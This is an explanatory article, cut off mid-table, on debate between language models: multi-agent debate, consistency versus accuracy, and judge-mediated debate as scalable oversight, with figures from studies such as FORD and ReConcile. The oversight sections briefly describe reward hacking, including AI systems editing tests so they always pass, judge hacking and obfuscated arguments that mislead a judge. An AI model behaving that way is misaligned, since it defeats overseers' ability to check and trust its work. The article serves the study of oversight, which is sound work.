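# Debate between language models: consistency, accuracy and human oversight

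## Two procedures called debate, and what each is meant to check

In a debate between language models, two or more AI systems try to settle a question by putting forward answers, reading one another's arguments and replying. Researchers use the name for two procedures with different purposes. One is meant to help a group of models reach a better answer than any of them would give alone. The other is meant to help a person, or a weaker model, judge the work of a system that outperforms them.

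*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows two copies of one model working on a school arithmetic problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. One copy set up the algebra wrongly, tried some values and arrived at 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and arrived at the correct total, 595. A user who cannot do the sum could pick one of the two answers at random, or ask more copies and take the most common answer. The user could also show each copy the other's working and let them argue, or put both answers, with the arguments for them, before a judge.

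### Why models disagree

A language model is a program that developers train on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes its output as a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software builds an answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and running the model again. A setting called the temperature controls how the software picks. At zero, it takes the most probable token each time, so the same question should always get the same answer. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that above zero, the software draws tokens at random, weighted by their probability, and that one bad draw early in a calculation can spoil everything after it. Some variation remains even at zero because of how the computing system runs the model, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026)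 distinguishes this randomness from deliberate sampling.

Different models can also disagree because their developers trained them on different text or tuned them in different ways, so the probabilities they assign differ. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*, set the temperature to zero and still found pairs of models that gave different answers. In one of their questions, which arithmetic can't settle, a person finds an old yearbook while cleaning and by the end of the day has cleaned nothing. ChatGPT chose the explanation that the person got lost in fond memories, while Davinci-003, another OpenAI model, chose the explanation that the person kept looking for more discoveries.

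### Consistency and accuracy

Researchers score models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. *Accuracy* is the share of questions where the model's answer matches the key. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so each answer is a single letter, and a program can easily check whether two models gave the same answer and whether it is right.

These are separate checks. *Inter-model consistency* is the degree to which different models give the same answer to the same question, whether or not it is correct. Xiong and colleagues track its absence with a measure they call INCON, the share of questions on which at least two models in a group give different answers. With two models and the gem problem, there are four possible outcomes:

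| | The right answer is among those given | The right answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **The models agree** | Both give 595 | Both give 225 |
| **The models disagree** | One gives 595, the other 225 | One gives 560, the other 225 |

INCON measures how often the two models' answers differ, whether or not either is right. Accuracy depends on which answers are right and which one the user finally takes. In an invented example, two models answer 100 questions. On 60 both are right, on 10 they share a wrong answer, on 20 they differ and one is right, and on 10 they differ and neither is right. INCON is then 30%. A user who picks a model at random whenever the two differ will get 70 questions right on average. One who accepts only shared answers will get 60 right and have no answer to 30 others. Xiong and colleagues used both of these rules as baselines. A referee who always chose the right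 answer when either model had given it would get 80 right. Getting more than 80 would require an answer that neither model gave at the start.

If the two models then discuss the 30 disputed questions until they agree on every one, INCON falls to zero whatever answers they settle on. Accuracy could end anywhere from 60, if they always settle on a wrong answer, to 90, if they always settle on the right one. They never discuss the 10 questions on which they made the same mistake. Less disagreement is therefore not evidence of higher accuracy, so an experiment has to measure the two separately.

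Voting is an alternative to discussion that uses less compute. A *majority vote* picks the most common answer among several models or samples that have not communicated. *Self-consistency* does the same with one model, sampled several times on the same question. A vote can only select an answer that one of the voters has already given. It selects a wrong answer when most voters make the same error, and it cannot choose between two models that disagree.

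### Multi-agent debate

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise in rounds, usually to reach one joint answer. Du and colleagues use one of the simplest versions, in which each copy of a model first answers alone. A program then pastes the other copies' responses into each copy's prompt (the text it receives as input), along with a request for an updated response, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. Most of their experiments used three copies and two rounds, because every extra copy and round requires more computation. In the gem problem, the copy that began at 225 first adopted the correct number of rubies but kept part of its mistake about the emeralds, which gave 560. It reached the correct answer, 595, in the next round.

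This procedure does not reward a copy for winning. Whether a copy holds its position or gives it up depends on the model's tendencies and the wording of the prompt, and Du and colleagues could make debates longer or shorter by changing that wording. Their models usually converged on one answer, though the rules do not guarantee it.

Other versions of debate vary widely, and Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, found no widely accepted definition of the method. Across the 151 set-ups in those studies, the group settles the final answer in 52.3%, a designated judge in 39.1%, and a combination of the two in 4.0%. Only 97 set-ups have a stated rule for reaching the answer. Of these, 46.4% use a majority vote, while 20.6% have the models talk until they all agree, usually with a limit on the number of rounds. Voting is therefore often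 the last step of a debate as well as an alternative to it, so a good final score alone does not show whether the improvement came from the discussion or the vote.

### Judge-mediated debate

In *judge-mediated debate*, two debaters argue before a judge (a person or a weaker model), who decides which answer or claim is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss, so the debaters have no reason to try to agree.

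Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used the typical form in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of at most 100 words. They wrote each turn simultaneously, so neither could answer the other until the next turn. The debate ended after the third turn, and the judge, who had picked a statement before reading the debate, picked again.

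Those debaters argued because a prompt told them to, but researchers can also train debaters to win. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a slide presentation by Bowman, describes a design that rewards the judge and the debaters differently. The judge learns from feedback on whether its answers are correct, using questions whose answers the experimenters know, while the debaters learn from the judge's confidence in the answers they defend. The judge may decline to decide if it finds neither case convincing. Because only the judge is rewarded directly for accuracy, the debaters will learn to be truthful only to the extent that the truth convinces the judge.

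Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish judge-mediated debate from multi-agent debate, the round-robin discussions that aim at better facts or reasoning. Multi-agent debate succeeds if the joint answer is right more often than the answer the same models would have reached with less compute, such as by voting, while judge-mediated debate succeeds if the judge is right more often than the same judge would have been without it. One of the debaters may have had the correct answer from the start, and the debate is meant to convey it to a judge who could not have found or checked it alone.

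Some protocols from 2023 mix the two procedures. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, an affirmative and a negative debater speak in a fixed order, and the prompt instructs the negative side to disagree. After each round, a third model acting as judge decides whether the correct solution has emerged and, if so, ends the debate. If the rounds run out, it extracts an answer from the transcript. The format resembles a courtroom, but neither side is rewarded for winning, and the purpose is to produce a better translation or puzzle solution. Xiong and colleagues had models that disagreed argue in turns until they reached a consensus or hit a limit. If they reached no consensus, the standard method weighted all the arguments equally. In a variant, GPT-4, which was stronger than either debater, decided the answer. That may well improve the answers,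 but it cannot show that debate helps a weak judge supervise strong systems, since a user with access to GPT-4 could have asked it directly.

### Supervising a system that outperforms its judge

Interest in weak judges comes from how developers train language models. After the first stage of training on text, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a common variant, another AI model supplies the ratings. Elasky and colleagues note that human ratings are expensive and that developers typically collect them in advance, so they can lag behind the model they are supposed to guide. Ratings from models cost less but are brittle and open to exploitation.

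More fundamentally, the rater may be unable to tell good work from bad. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many choices, most of them defensible, and rules that nobody thought to include in the instructions. For instance, the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper may have no way to tell if it did. Even an expert would find the whole output very hard to evaluate directly.

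*Scalable oversight* refers to methods by which a weaker supervisor can accurately judge the work of a stronger AI system. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask that such supervision remain reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, even when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. Judge-mediated debate is one candidate, based on the hope that an opponent with the same abilities will point out what the judge would have missed.

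Poor judgments do more harm in training than in an examination, because the model adapts to them. *Reward hacking* means raising the score given by a judge or reward model (a model trained to predict ratings) without doing the intended task better. Li and colleagues mention AI systems that, in slightly misconfigured programming exercises, edited the tests to always pass. When the score comes from a judge, a model can raise it by exploiting the judge's biases and prior beliefs, which Carro and colleagues call *judge hacking*.

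Debate can also fail when the judge is unbiased. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument containing an error that neither the honest debater nor the judge can feasibly locate. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge a specific mistake.

To test whether an opponent helps, experimenters compare debate with a procedure that has no opponent. This is usually *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in many experiments the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time.

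Experimenters also need questions that they can mark but that the judge cannot answer unaided. Bowman and colleagues recommend tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The ordinary participants supervise the model without expert help, and the experts assess the result only afterwards. Experimenters can also give the debaters *private evidence*, which the judge cannot read. In the experiments on Bowman's slides, this was a short story, and the judge saw only the excerpts that the debaters chose to quote. Carro and colleagues withheld no text and relied on the difference in ability between a strong model and its judges, who were lay people or less capable models. A debate that helps a judge who lacks a document may not help one who lacks a skill.

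### Four positions

Researchers disagree about what the arguing contributes. Some think models correct one another's errors when they read one another's reasons, which makes the joint answer right more often. Others think most of the improvement comes from collecting several answers and counting votes, and that argument adds little. When models debate before a judge, some researchers expect the debate to favour the truth, because they think a lie is harder to sustain than to expose. Others expect it to favour the more persuasive debater, whichever side it argues.

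## The case that models correct one another by arguing

Researchers who think that argument corrects errors point out that models make different mistakes. If models write out their reasoning, one may catch a faulty step that another missed. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) add in *ReConcile* that a group succeeds only if its members offer different solutions, can tell how confident each of them is, and can convince one another.

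If they are right, a discussion could sometimes reach a correct answer that nobody had at the start, which a vote cannot do.

The experiments that first made this case date from 2023, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. The scores are now useful for comparing each method with the alternatives at the time.

### Copies of one model reading one another's answers

Du and colleagues ran their debates between copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, usually with three copies and two rounds. Gordon (2023), in *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models*, describes the final output as a majority vote across the models' solutions, so the score for debate already reflects a vote.

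The experiments used three reasoning tasks and three factual ones. The reasoning tasks were evaluating arithmetic expressions, solving school mathematics problems, and choosing a good next move in a chess game, with a chess engine scoring the move. For the factual tasks, the models wrote short biographies of computer scientists, answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and named a legal move for a given chess piece.

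| Task | One copy, one answer | One copy reviewing its own answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Choosing a chess move (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 122.9 |
| Biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | 73.8% |
| Exam questions | 63.9% | 57.7% | 71.1% |
| Naming a legal chess move | 29.3% | 38.8% | 45.2% |

Debate scored highest on all six tasks. All the methods used the same model and starting prompt, but they differed in the number of model calls. A single answer takes one call, while three copies debating over two rounds take at least six. The fairest comparison in the study was with a majority vote, which Du and colleagues ran only on the reasoning tasks. The vote scored 81.0% on school mathematics, four points below debate, and each score had a standard error of nearly four points. The factual tasks had no vote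 for comparison, so debate's gains there could come from having more answers to choose from. Later experiments test this directly by giving voting and debate the same amount of computation.

Du and colleagues also report debates in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one, and they print an example with two copies. A vote on the initial answers could not have produced the correct answer. However, they do not count such cases, and in another of their transcripts, a copy that had the right answer is argued out of it. The effect on accuracy depends on how often each kind of change happens, which cannot be determined from two transcripts.

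Chen and colleagues later ran the same procedure as a baseline for their own method, on 100 questions per benchmark, and found narrower benefits. Three copies of ChatGPT did much better than one on two sets of mathematics problems, scoring 83.0% against 73.7% on GSM8K (school problems) and 65.3% against 44.7% on AQuA (multiple-choice problems). They did slightly worse than one copy on two tests of common sense. Three copies of Claude 2, an Anthropic model, scored 70.7% on GSM8K, while a single copy scored 79.3%. Chen and colleagues suspect that copies of one model give answers too similar for the discussion to add anything.

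### Whether a model can correct itself alone

Liang and colleagues argue in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that a model needs an opponent because it usually cannot find its own mistakes by thinking again. They call this problem *degeneration of thought*. Once a model has become confident in an answer, further reflection produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They suggest that this happens because of biases picked up in training, resistance to changing course, and a lack of outside feedback.

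In one of their examples, circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls once around the outside of it without slipping. The problem is to find how many times A turns. The correct answer is 4, because B's circumference is three times A's, which accounts for three turns, and travelling around B adds one more. GPT-3.5 answered 3. When asked to reflect, it responded that it had understood the problem, used the correct formula and calculated correctly, and it kept its answer. In a debate, the copy assigned to the negative side objected that the first answer had left out the trip around B, and the judge accepted 4.

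To measure how firmly models lock into an answer, Liang and colleagues forced them through five rounds of either reflection or debate and marked by hand whether each round contradicted the one before. Models seldom contradicted themselves when reflecting, while debaters disagreed far more often. But the prompt tells the negative debater to disagree, so this comparison is weaker evidence for debate than the models' scores.

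The researchers built a set of 200 arithmetic questions that each have an appealing wrong answer, like the circle puzzle. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% of them right. Reflection raised this to 27.5%, self-consistency to 29.5% and debate to 37.0%. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% on its own. They also tested Chinese sentences that are mistranslated if taken literally. GPT-3.5 translated one as "Eat up an enemy division", and reflection left it unchanged. In the debate, the negative side argued that the verb means "eliminate" in a military context. The judge found no winner after the first exchange and chose "eliminate" after the second. Three professional translators rated translations of the 200 sentences whose meaning depended on an ambiguous word, without knowing which method had produced each one. The average score out of 5 was 3.14 for GPT-3.5, 3.43 with reflection, 3.78 with debate and 3.41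 for GPT-4 alone.

Both test sets suit a method that orders one side to object, because an opponent who always disagrees is usually right when three-quarters of first answers are wrong. On more ordinary problems, where first answers are mostly right, the same instruction could lower accuracy. Accuracy still rose when Liang and colleagues tested such problems, though the gains were often smaller. It rose from 70.2% to 73.8% on school mathematics and from 57.2% to 58.8% on questions about coloured objects. The largest gain, from 56.4% to 65.2%, was on questions about dates. These extra tests did not compare the method with voting.

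The models also generated less text with reflection than with debate. On the arithmetic puzzles, reflection took 1.83 times as much text as a single reasoned answer, and debate took 2.46 times as much. Liang and colleagues do not state how many samples the self-consistency vote used, so it may have generated more or less text to score 29.5% than debate did to score 37.0%.

More argument did not help further. Adding a third and then a fourth debater lowered the translators' average from 3.69 to 3.58 and then 3.49, apparently because the models lost track of long transcripts. Translations were better when the judge could end a debate early than when the debate was forced to continue. Ordering the sides to disagree on every point worked less well than telling them they need not fully agree. The method therefore relies on a judge that can recognise a good answer when it appears, and Liang and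 colleagues doubt that the judge is impartial when the debaters are different models. Judging debates between itself and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 picked its own translation in 136 of 200 cases when it spoke second and in 120 when it spoke first. Liang and colleagues read this as favouritism, but GPT-4 was also the better translator, so a fair judge might have chosen similarly.

Other experiments from 2023 also found that models gain little from reviewing their own answers, though not always because they are stuck on them. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT criticise and rewrite its own answers on five benchmarks, and its accuracy rose or fell by about two points at most. Du and colleagues found that self-review lowered the score on exam questions from 63.9% to 57.7%. A model stuck on its first answers would have scored the same both times, so a model working alone at least sometimes replaces correct answers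 with wrong ones.

### Whether the models need to be different

If debate needs disagreement, models with different training should provide more of it than copies of one model. Du and colleagues briefly tried a debate between ChatGPT and Google's Bard on 20 mathematics problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two solved 17 by debating. Xiong and colleagues also had different models argue, and one of their main concerns was consistency between models.

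Chen and colleagues designed their method, ReConcile, around mixing different models. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each give an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. If all three agree, the process stops. Otherwise, each model receives a prompt that groups the answers (for example, two yes and one no) and includes the explanations and confidences. The prompt also contains four worked examples for each of the other models, in which an explanation written by a person had led that model to correct a wrong answer. These examples are meant to teach each model which explanations change the others' answers. The models then revise their answers, for at most three rounds.

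A weighted vote decides the team's answer. Models tend to report high confidence whatever they say, so Chen and colleagues convert each stated confidence *p* into a weight *f*(*p*) that spreads the values out:

| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| exactly 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 up to 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 up to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

The team's answer is the one whose supporters have the largest total weight. One model that reports full confidence (weight 1.0) therefore outvotes two that each report a confidence of 0.75 (total weight 0.6). The weights made only a modest difference. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated steps of reasoning, the weighted vote scored 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for a plain majority vote.

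ReConcile scored higher than every method built on the same three models on all five of the main benchmarks. Its lead was large on questions about dates (86.7%, against 78.7% for the best rival) and very small on AQuA (66.0% against 65.3%). Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of model calls more carefully than the other early studies did. They gave self-consistency the same average number of calls as ReConcile, and in a further test gave it nine, the most that ReConcile uses. With nine samples, self-consistency roughly matched ReConcile on school mathematics (85.7% against ReConcile's 85.3%) but still scored lower on the other four benchmarks.

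But the samples in those votes all came from ChatGPT, and Claude 2 was the stronger model on every benchmark. On the date questions, a single answer from Claude 2 was right 78.7% of the time, while a vote among nine ChatGPT answers was right 70.3% of the time. The comparison matches the number of calls but not the quality of the models, so part of ReConcile's lead may come from including Claude 2. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, later criticised research on multi-agent debate for weak baselines and limited benchmark coverage, though they too favour mixing different models.

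Comparing the same three models before and after discussion is a better test of the discussion itself. On StrategyQA, their weighted vote was right 74.3% of the time before discussion, 77.0% after one round and 79.0% after two. A third round brought no further gain. Each model also became more accurate individually, with ChatGPT rising from 71.0% to 77.0%. Voting can't explain these individual gains, because it doesn't change the models' own answers. With three copies of ChatGPT, the final score was only 72.2%. This is the most direct evidence from 2023 that reading other models' reasons can make answers more accurate, and that the models need to differ for it to work.

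ReConcile's results have two limitations. Without the worked examples of convincing explanations, its final score on StrategyQA fell to 74.5%, about the same as the vote before discussion. Most of the benefit there seems to have depended on help from people who knew the answers, though ReConcile still did well on the date questions, where Chen and colleagues had no such explanations to offer. The second limitation is that ReConcile stops as soon as the models agree. If all three are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer, so they never discuss it. On StrategyQA, discussion could therefore only spread a correct answer that at least one model already had.

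### Cross-examining a claim

An argument can also help a user decide whether to trust an existing answer. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) borrows its method from the courtroom, where a lawyer questions a witness to try to draw out a contradiction. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. Another, the examiner, asks it a set of questions and may follow up on the answers for up to five turns. The examiner then judges the claim correct or incorrect.

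In one case the examinee had claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked directly, it named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and described Hera as the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner ruled the original claim incorrect. The same model can play both roles with different prompts, as in most of these experiments, so the check needs no second source of knowledge. It relies on false claims being more likely than true ones to contradict the model's other statements.

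Cohen and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected, and *precision*, the share of rejected claims that were false. When GPT-3 examined its own answers to trivia questions, taking the majority verdict from three examinations gave a recall of 72.1% and a precision of 83.1%. Asking the model whether it was sure gave a similar precision, 80.3%, but caught only 19.8% of the false claims. Cross-examination also beat simple questioning when ChatGPT examined claims by LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model from Meta.

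These comparisons did not equalise the number of calls to the model. An examination took six or seven questions on average, and the majority verdict used three examinations, while asking the model whether it was sure takes one extra question. Repetition accounts for part of the result. On a score that combines precision and recall, one examination of GPT-3's trivia claims reached 72.1 and three reached 77.2. Leaving out the follow-up questions gave 71.1, so if that version used a single examination, the follow-ups added about a point. Cohen and colleagues did not test a vote among repeated answers to the original question, which would have been a useful comparison.

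They also had the models write false claims on purpose. With majority verdicts, ChatGPT as examiner rejected 87% to 99% of these claims, depending on the source of the questions. The set contained no true claims, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

Argument can fail to expose a false claim when a model defends it with other false claims that are consistent with it. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations closely and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given false answers during questioning. For instance, when asked to support its claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, one model repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each, and the model's description fits a cube. Its answers were consistent with each other, so the examiner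 found no contradiction.

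## What the 2023 study of inter-model consistency measured and found

Most early experiments scored a debate only by the accuracy of its final answer. Xiong and colleagues also measured how often different models disagreed before and after a debate, so their results can be used to compare how debate affects consistency and accuracy.

The study was published in December 2023, and its procedure is called FORD, short for Formal Debate framework. A preprint, *Examining the Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2023), reports the same three kinds of debate but gives different figures for some of the debates involving GPT-4.

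### Questions and models

The questions came from seven existing benchmarks of common sense and numbered 11,413 in all.

| Benchmark | What it asks about | Options | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | Which event best explains an outcome | 2 | 1,507 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, such as what absorbs extra ink from a pen | 5 | 1,221 |
| COPA | Simple causes and effects, such as why a body cast a shadow | 2 | 500 |
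| e-CARE | Causes and effects, including scientific ones | 2 | 2,122 |
| Social IQa | How people feel and why they act | 3 | 1,935 |
| PIQA | Physical tasks, such as what to pour boiled butter into | 2 | 1,838 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps, such as whether a pear would sink | 2 | 2,290 |

Xiong and colleagues used six models. Four came from OpenAI: ChatGPT, another version of it called ChatGPT-0301, Davinci-003 and GPT-4. The other two, LLaMA and Vicuna, are much smaller. Vicuna is LLaMA trained further on conversations people had with ChatGPT.

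Differences in prompting may explain some of the disagreements. ChatGPT received only the question, while Davinci-003, LLaMA and Vicuna also received a few worked examples, most with reasoning that ChatGPT had written. But LLaMA and Vicuna received identical prompts and still disagreed often, so prompting can't explain all the disagreements. Random sampling can't explain them either, because the temperature was set to zero.

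### INCON and the two baselines

For each pair of models, Xiong and colleagues sorted the questions by which model was right. On αNLI, the counts for ChatGPT and Davinci-003 were:

| | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Davinci-003 right** | 1,042 | 163 |
| **Davinci-003 wrong** | 121 | 181 |

To calculate INCON, they add the two cells in which only one model is right and divide by the total:

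INCON = (163 + 121) / 1,507 = 18.85%

This formula counts every disagreement when a question has two options, because two models that are both wrong must have chosen the same answer. With more options, they can choose different wrong answers, which the formula doesn't count. It therefore understates how often the models disagree on CommonsenseQA and Social IQa.

The study has two baselines. *Syn-Soft* is the models' average accuracy, which is what trusting one model at random would give on average. *Syn-Hard* is the percentage of questions that all the models get right. On αNLI, the pair's Syn-Soft was 78.57% and its Syn-Hard was 69.14%.

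Syn-Hard is easy to beat because it marks every disputed question as wrong. Two models that settled each dispute by tossing a coin would beat Syn-Hard comfortably and match Syn-Soft on average. The more useful comparisons are with Syn-Soft and with the better of the two models on its own.

Xiong and colleagues reported that different types of model disagreed on nearly 20% to 30% of questions in every benchmark except COPA, which was easy. The accuracies they report imply a slightly wider range outside COPA, with an INCON of 17% to 25% for ChatGPT and Davinci-003 and 24% to 36% for LLaMA and Vicuna. The two versions of ChatGPT disagreed on only 2% to 6% of questions.

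When two models disagreed, each was right about equally often. This was true even of ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301, so each version answered some questions that the other got wrong. Xiong and colleagues warn that experiments run on one version may not be reproducible on another.

### The three steps of a FORD debate

First, each model chooses an answer and writes a short explanation. If the models agree, their answer stands and there is no debate.

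If the models disagree, they take turns responding. Each model reads the question and the earlier arguments, then either defends its answer or changes it. The debate ends when they agree or reach a limit, which was six responses for most pairs and four for the two versions of ChatGPT. Xiong and colleagues removed sentences that stated a model's chosen answer, so that the other model would respond to its reasons.

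The prompt tells each model that the other's opinion may be wrong and that it can ignore any incorrect part. But it ends with the question "Do you think I am more reasonable?", which may encourage the model to concede and may account for some of the agreement that follows.

The third step produces a summary and a conclusion without a judge in the usual sense. In the standard version, a template joins the arguments with words such as "while" and "however". If the models have agreed, their shared answer is final. If they haven't, a program picks the answer supported by the most arguments.

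In the yearbook question, ChatGPT replied to Davinci-003 that people commonly lose track of time when they look through old photographs and memories. Davinci-003 agreed and repeated ChatGPT's argument almost word for word, which settled the answer. It is hard to tell from the transcript alone whether Davinci-003 agreed because of the argument or would have agreed with any confident reply.

### Debates between comparable models

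Xiong and colleagues held what they call fair debates between three pairs of models with similar abilities. These are the average accuracies across the seven benchmarks:

| Pair | Each model alone | Syn-Soft | Syn-Hard | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | 79.21% and 79.31% | 79.29% | 70.35% | 81.63% |
| ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301 | 79.21% and 79.34% | 79.28% | 77.14% | 80.05% |
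| LLaMA and Vicuna | 68.58% and 66.87% | 67.72% | 53.74% | 71.84% |

INCON fell after every round. It dropped almost to zero for both pairs of OpenAI models, while LLaMA and Vicuna still gave different answers to some questions at the round limit. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the OpenAI models agreed more readily because they are larger and were trained with human feedback.

Accuracy rose by much less. Debate between ChatGPT and Davinci-003 scored 2.3 points above the better model's average, and most of this gain came from two benchmarks. Debate scored 84.60% on PIQA, compared with 80.74% for the better model, and 83.74% on e-CARE, compared with 81.53%. The gains on three other benchmarks were tiny, working out to one more correct answer on COPA, two more on CommonsenseQA and three more on StrategyQA.

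The two versions of ChatGPT gained the least from debate, probably because they rarely disagreed. LLaMA and Vicuna gained 3.3 points over the higher of their two individual averages, although on Social IQa their debates scored lower (63.67%) than Vicuna alone (64.65%).

### How the disputes on e-CARE ended

The accuracies that Xiong and colleagues report for e-CARE are enough to calculate how many disputes between ChatGPT and Davinci-003 ended with the right answer, though the paper does not give this breakdown.

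| Before the debate | Share of questions | Number | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 71.96% | 1,527 | 1,527 |
| The models disagree | 17.30% | 367 | 250 |
| Both models wrong | 10.74% | 228 | 0 |

Debate therefore settled about 68% of the disputed questions correctly. ChatGPT, the better model on this benchmark, had been right on 203 of them, so always trusting ChatGPT would have settled 55% correctly. On PIQA, the same pair settled 78% of their disputes correctly, compared with 59% for always trusting ChatGPT.

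The published paper gives two figures for the e-CARE debate, 83.74% in the main table and 84.74% in a table on speaking order. The breakdown uses 83.74%. The average of 81.63% across the seven benchmarks is correct only with that figure, so 84.74% is probably a misprint.

These results support the view that argument corrects errors, since the outcome of a dispute depended partly on which model was right. But they do not prove that the models weighed each other's reasons. A model may concede more easily when it was initially unsure, and it may be unsure more often when it is wrong. In that case, a confidence-weighted vote like ReConcile's might settle many of the same disputes correctly without any discussion, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

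The effect on accuracy can be written as a formula. Let *a* be the share of questions that both models get right at the start, *d* the share they dispute, and *s* the share of disputes that debate settles correctly. On questions with two options, accuracy after debate is *a* + *d* × *s*. If the better model was right in a share *t* of the disputes, its accuracy alone is *a* + *d* × *t*. The gain from debate is the difference:

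gain = *d* × (*s* − *t*)

For e-CARE, this is 17.30 × (0.68 − 0.55), or about 2.2 points. Debate helps most when the models disagree often, neither is right much more often than the other, and the discussion tends to end on the correct answer. If one model is right in nearly all the disputes, *t* is close to 1 and debate can improve only slightly on that model's accuracy.

Debate raised the share of e-CARE questions on which the models agreed from about 83% to almost 100%, but their accuracy was only 2.2 points higher than ChatGPT's. The models were right on 68% of the questions they settled by debate, compared with about 87% of the 1,755 on which they agreed at the start. A user who sees only the final answers can't tell these two groups apart, so a record of the initial disagreements would be useful.

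The 228 shared errors never entered a debate. Even if the models had settled every dispute correctly, their accuracy could not have exceeded 89.26%.

The multiple-choice format further limits what the study can show. Five of the seven benchmarks had two options per question, and the other two left little more room for a new answer. With two options, debate can only spread a correct answer that one of the models already had, as with ReConcile on StrategyQA. On an open question, both models may also be wrong in different ways, which would make their disputes harder to settle.

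### When one model is much stronger

Xiong and colleagues also held debates in which one model was clearly better than the other. When ChatGPT debated GPT-4 on PIQA, the pair scored 92.71% in the published version of the study. GPT-4 alone scored 95.21%, so a user with access to GPT-4 would have done better without the debate.

Before the debate, both models were right on 1,452 of the 1,838 questions and both were wrong on 56. They disagreed on the other 330, and GPT-4 was right on 298 of these, so always trusting GPT-4 would have settled about 90% of the disagreements correctly. By calculation, debate settled about 76% correctly, or 252, a net loss of 46 questions compared with GPT-4 alone. To improve on GPT-4, debate would have had to gain more of the 32 questions that only ChatGPT answered correctly than it lost of the 298.

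In the preprint, Xiong and colleagues report a score of 94.18% for this debate, which would mean that it settled about 85% of the disputes correctly. Debate scored below GPT-4 in both versions of the paper, but by different amounts.

The preprint also contains enough data to do the same calculation for three other mismatched debates. The figures for disputes in this table are again calculated from the reported scores.

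| Debate | Disputed questions | Settled correctly by debate | Settled correctly by trusting the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003, e-CARE | 367 | 68% | 55% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003, PIQA | 377 | 78% | 59% |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, e-CARE | 272 | 68% | 67% |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4, PIQA | 330 | 76% | 90% |
| LLaMA and ChatGPT, e-CARE | 697 | 52% | 72% |
| LLaMA and ChatGPT, PIQA | 528 | 51% | 68% |

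On e-CARE, debates between GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about as accurate as GPT-4 alone (86.00% against 85.96%). Debates between ChatGPT and LLaMA were less accurate than ChatGPT alone, both on e-CARE (74.88% against 81.53%) and on PIQA (75.84% against 80.74%). The models settled about half of their disputes correctly, which is about the rate expected by chance.

The preprint's tables for mismatched pairs list the same figure for Syn-Soft as for Syn-Hard, which makes these debates look more successful than they were. For LLaMA and ChatGPT on e-CARE, both are listed as 57.82%. By the study's formula, Syn-Soft should be the average of the two models' accuracies, or 74.25%, and debate beat that average by less than a point.

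Xiong and colleagues measured *dominance*, the degree to which a model prevails in a debate. A model scores high if it keeps its position while its opponent concedes, and the two opponents' scores add up to 100%.

| Debate | Benchmark | ChatGPT's dominance | Opponent's dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | e-CARE | 53.69% | 46.31% |
| ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | PIQA | 53.04% | 46.96% |
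| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | e-CARE | 7.64% | 92.36% |
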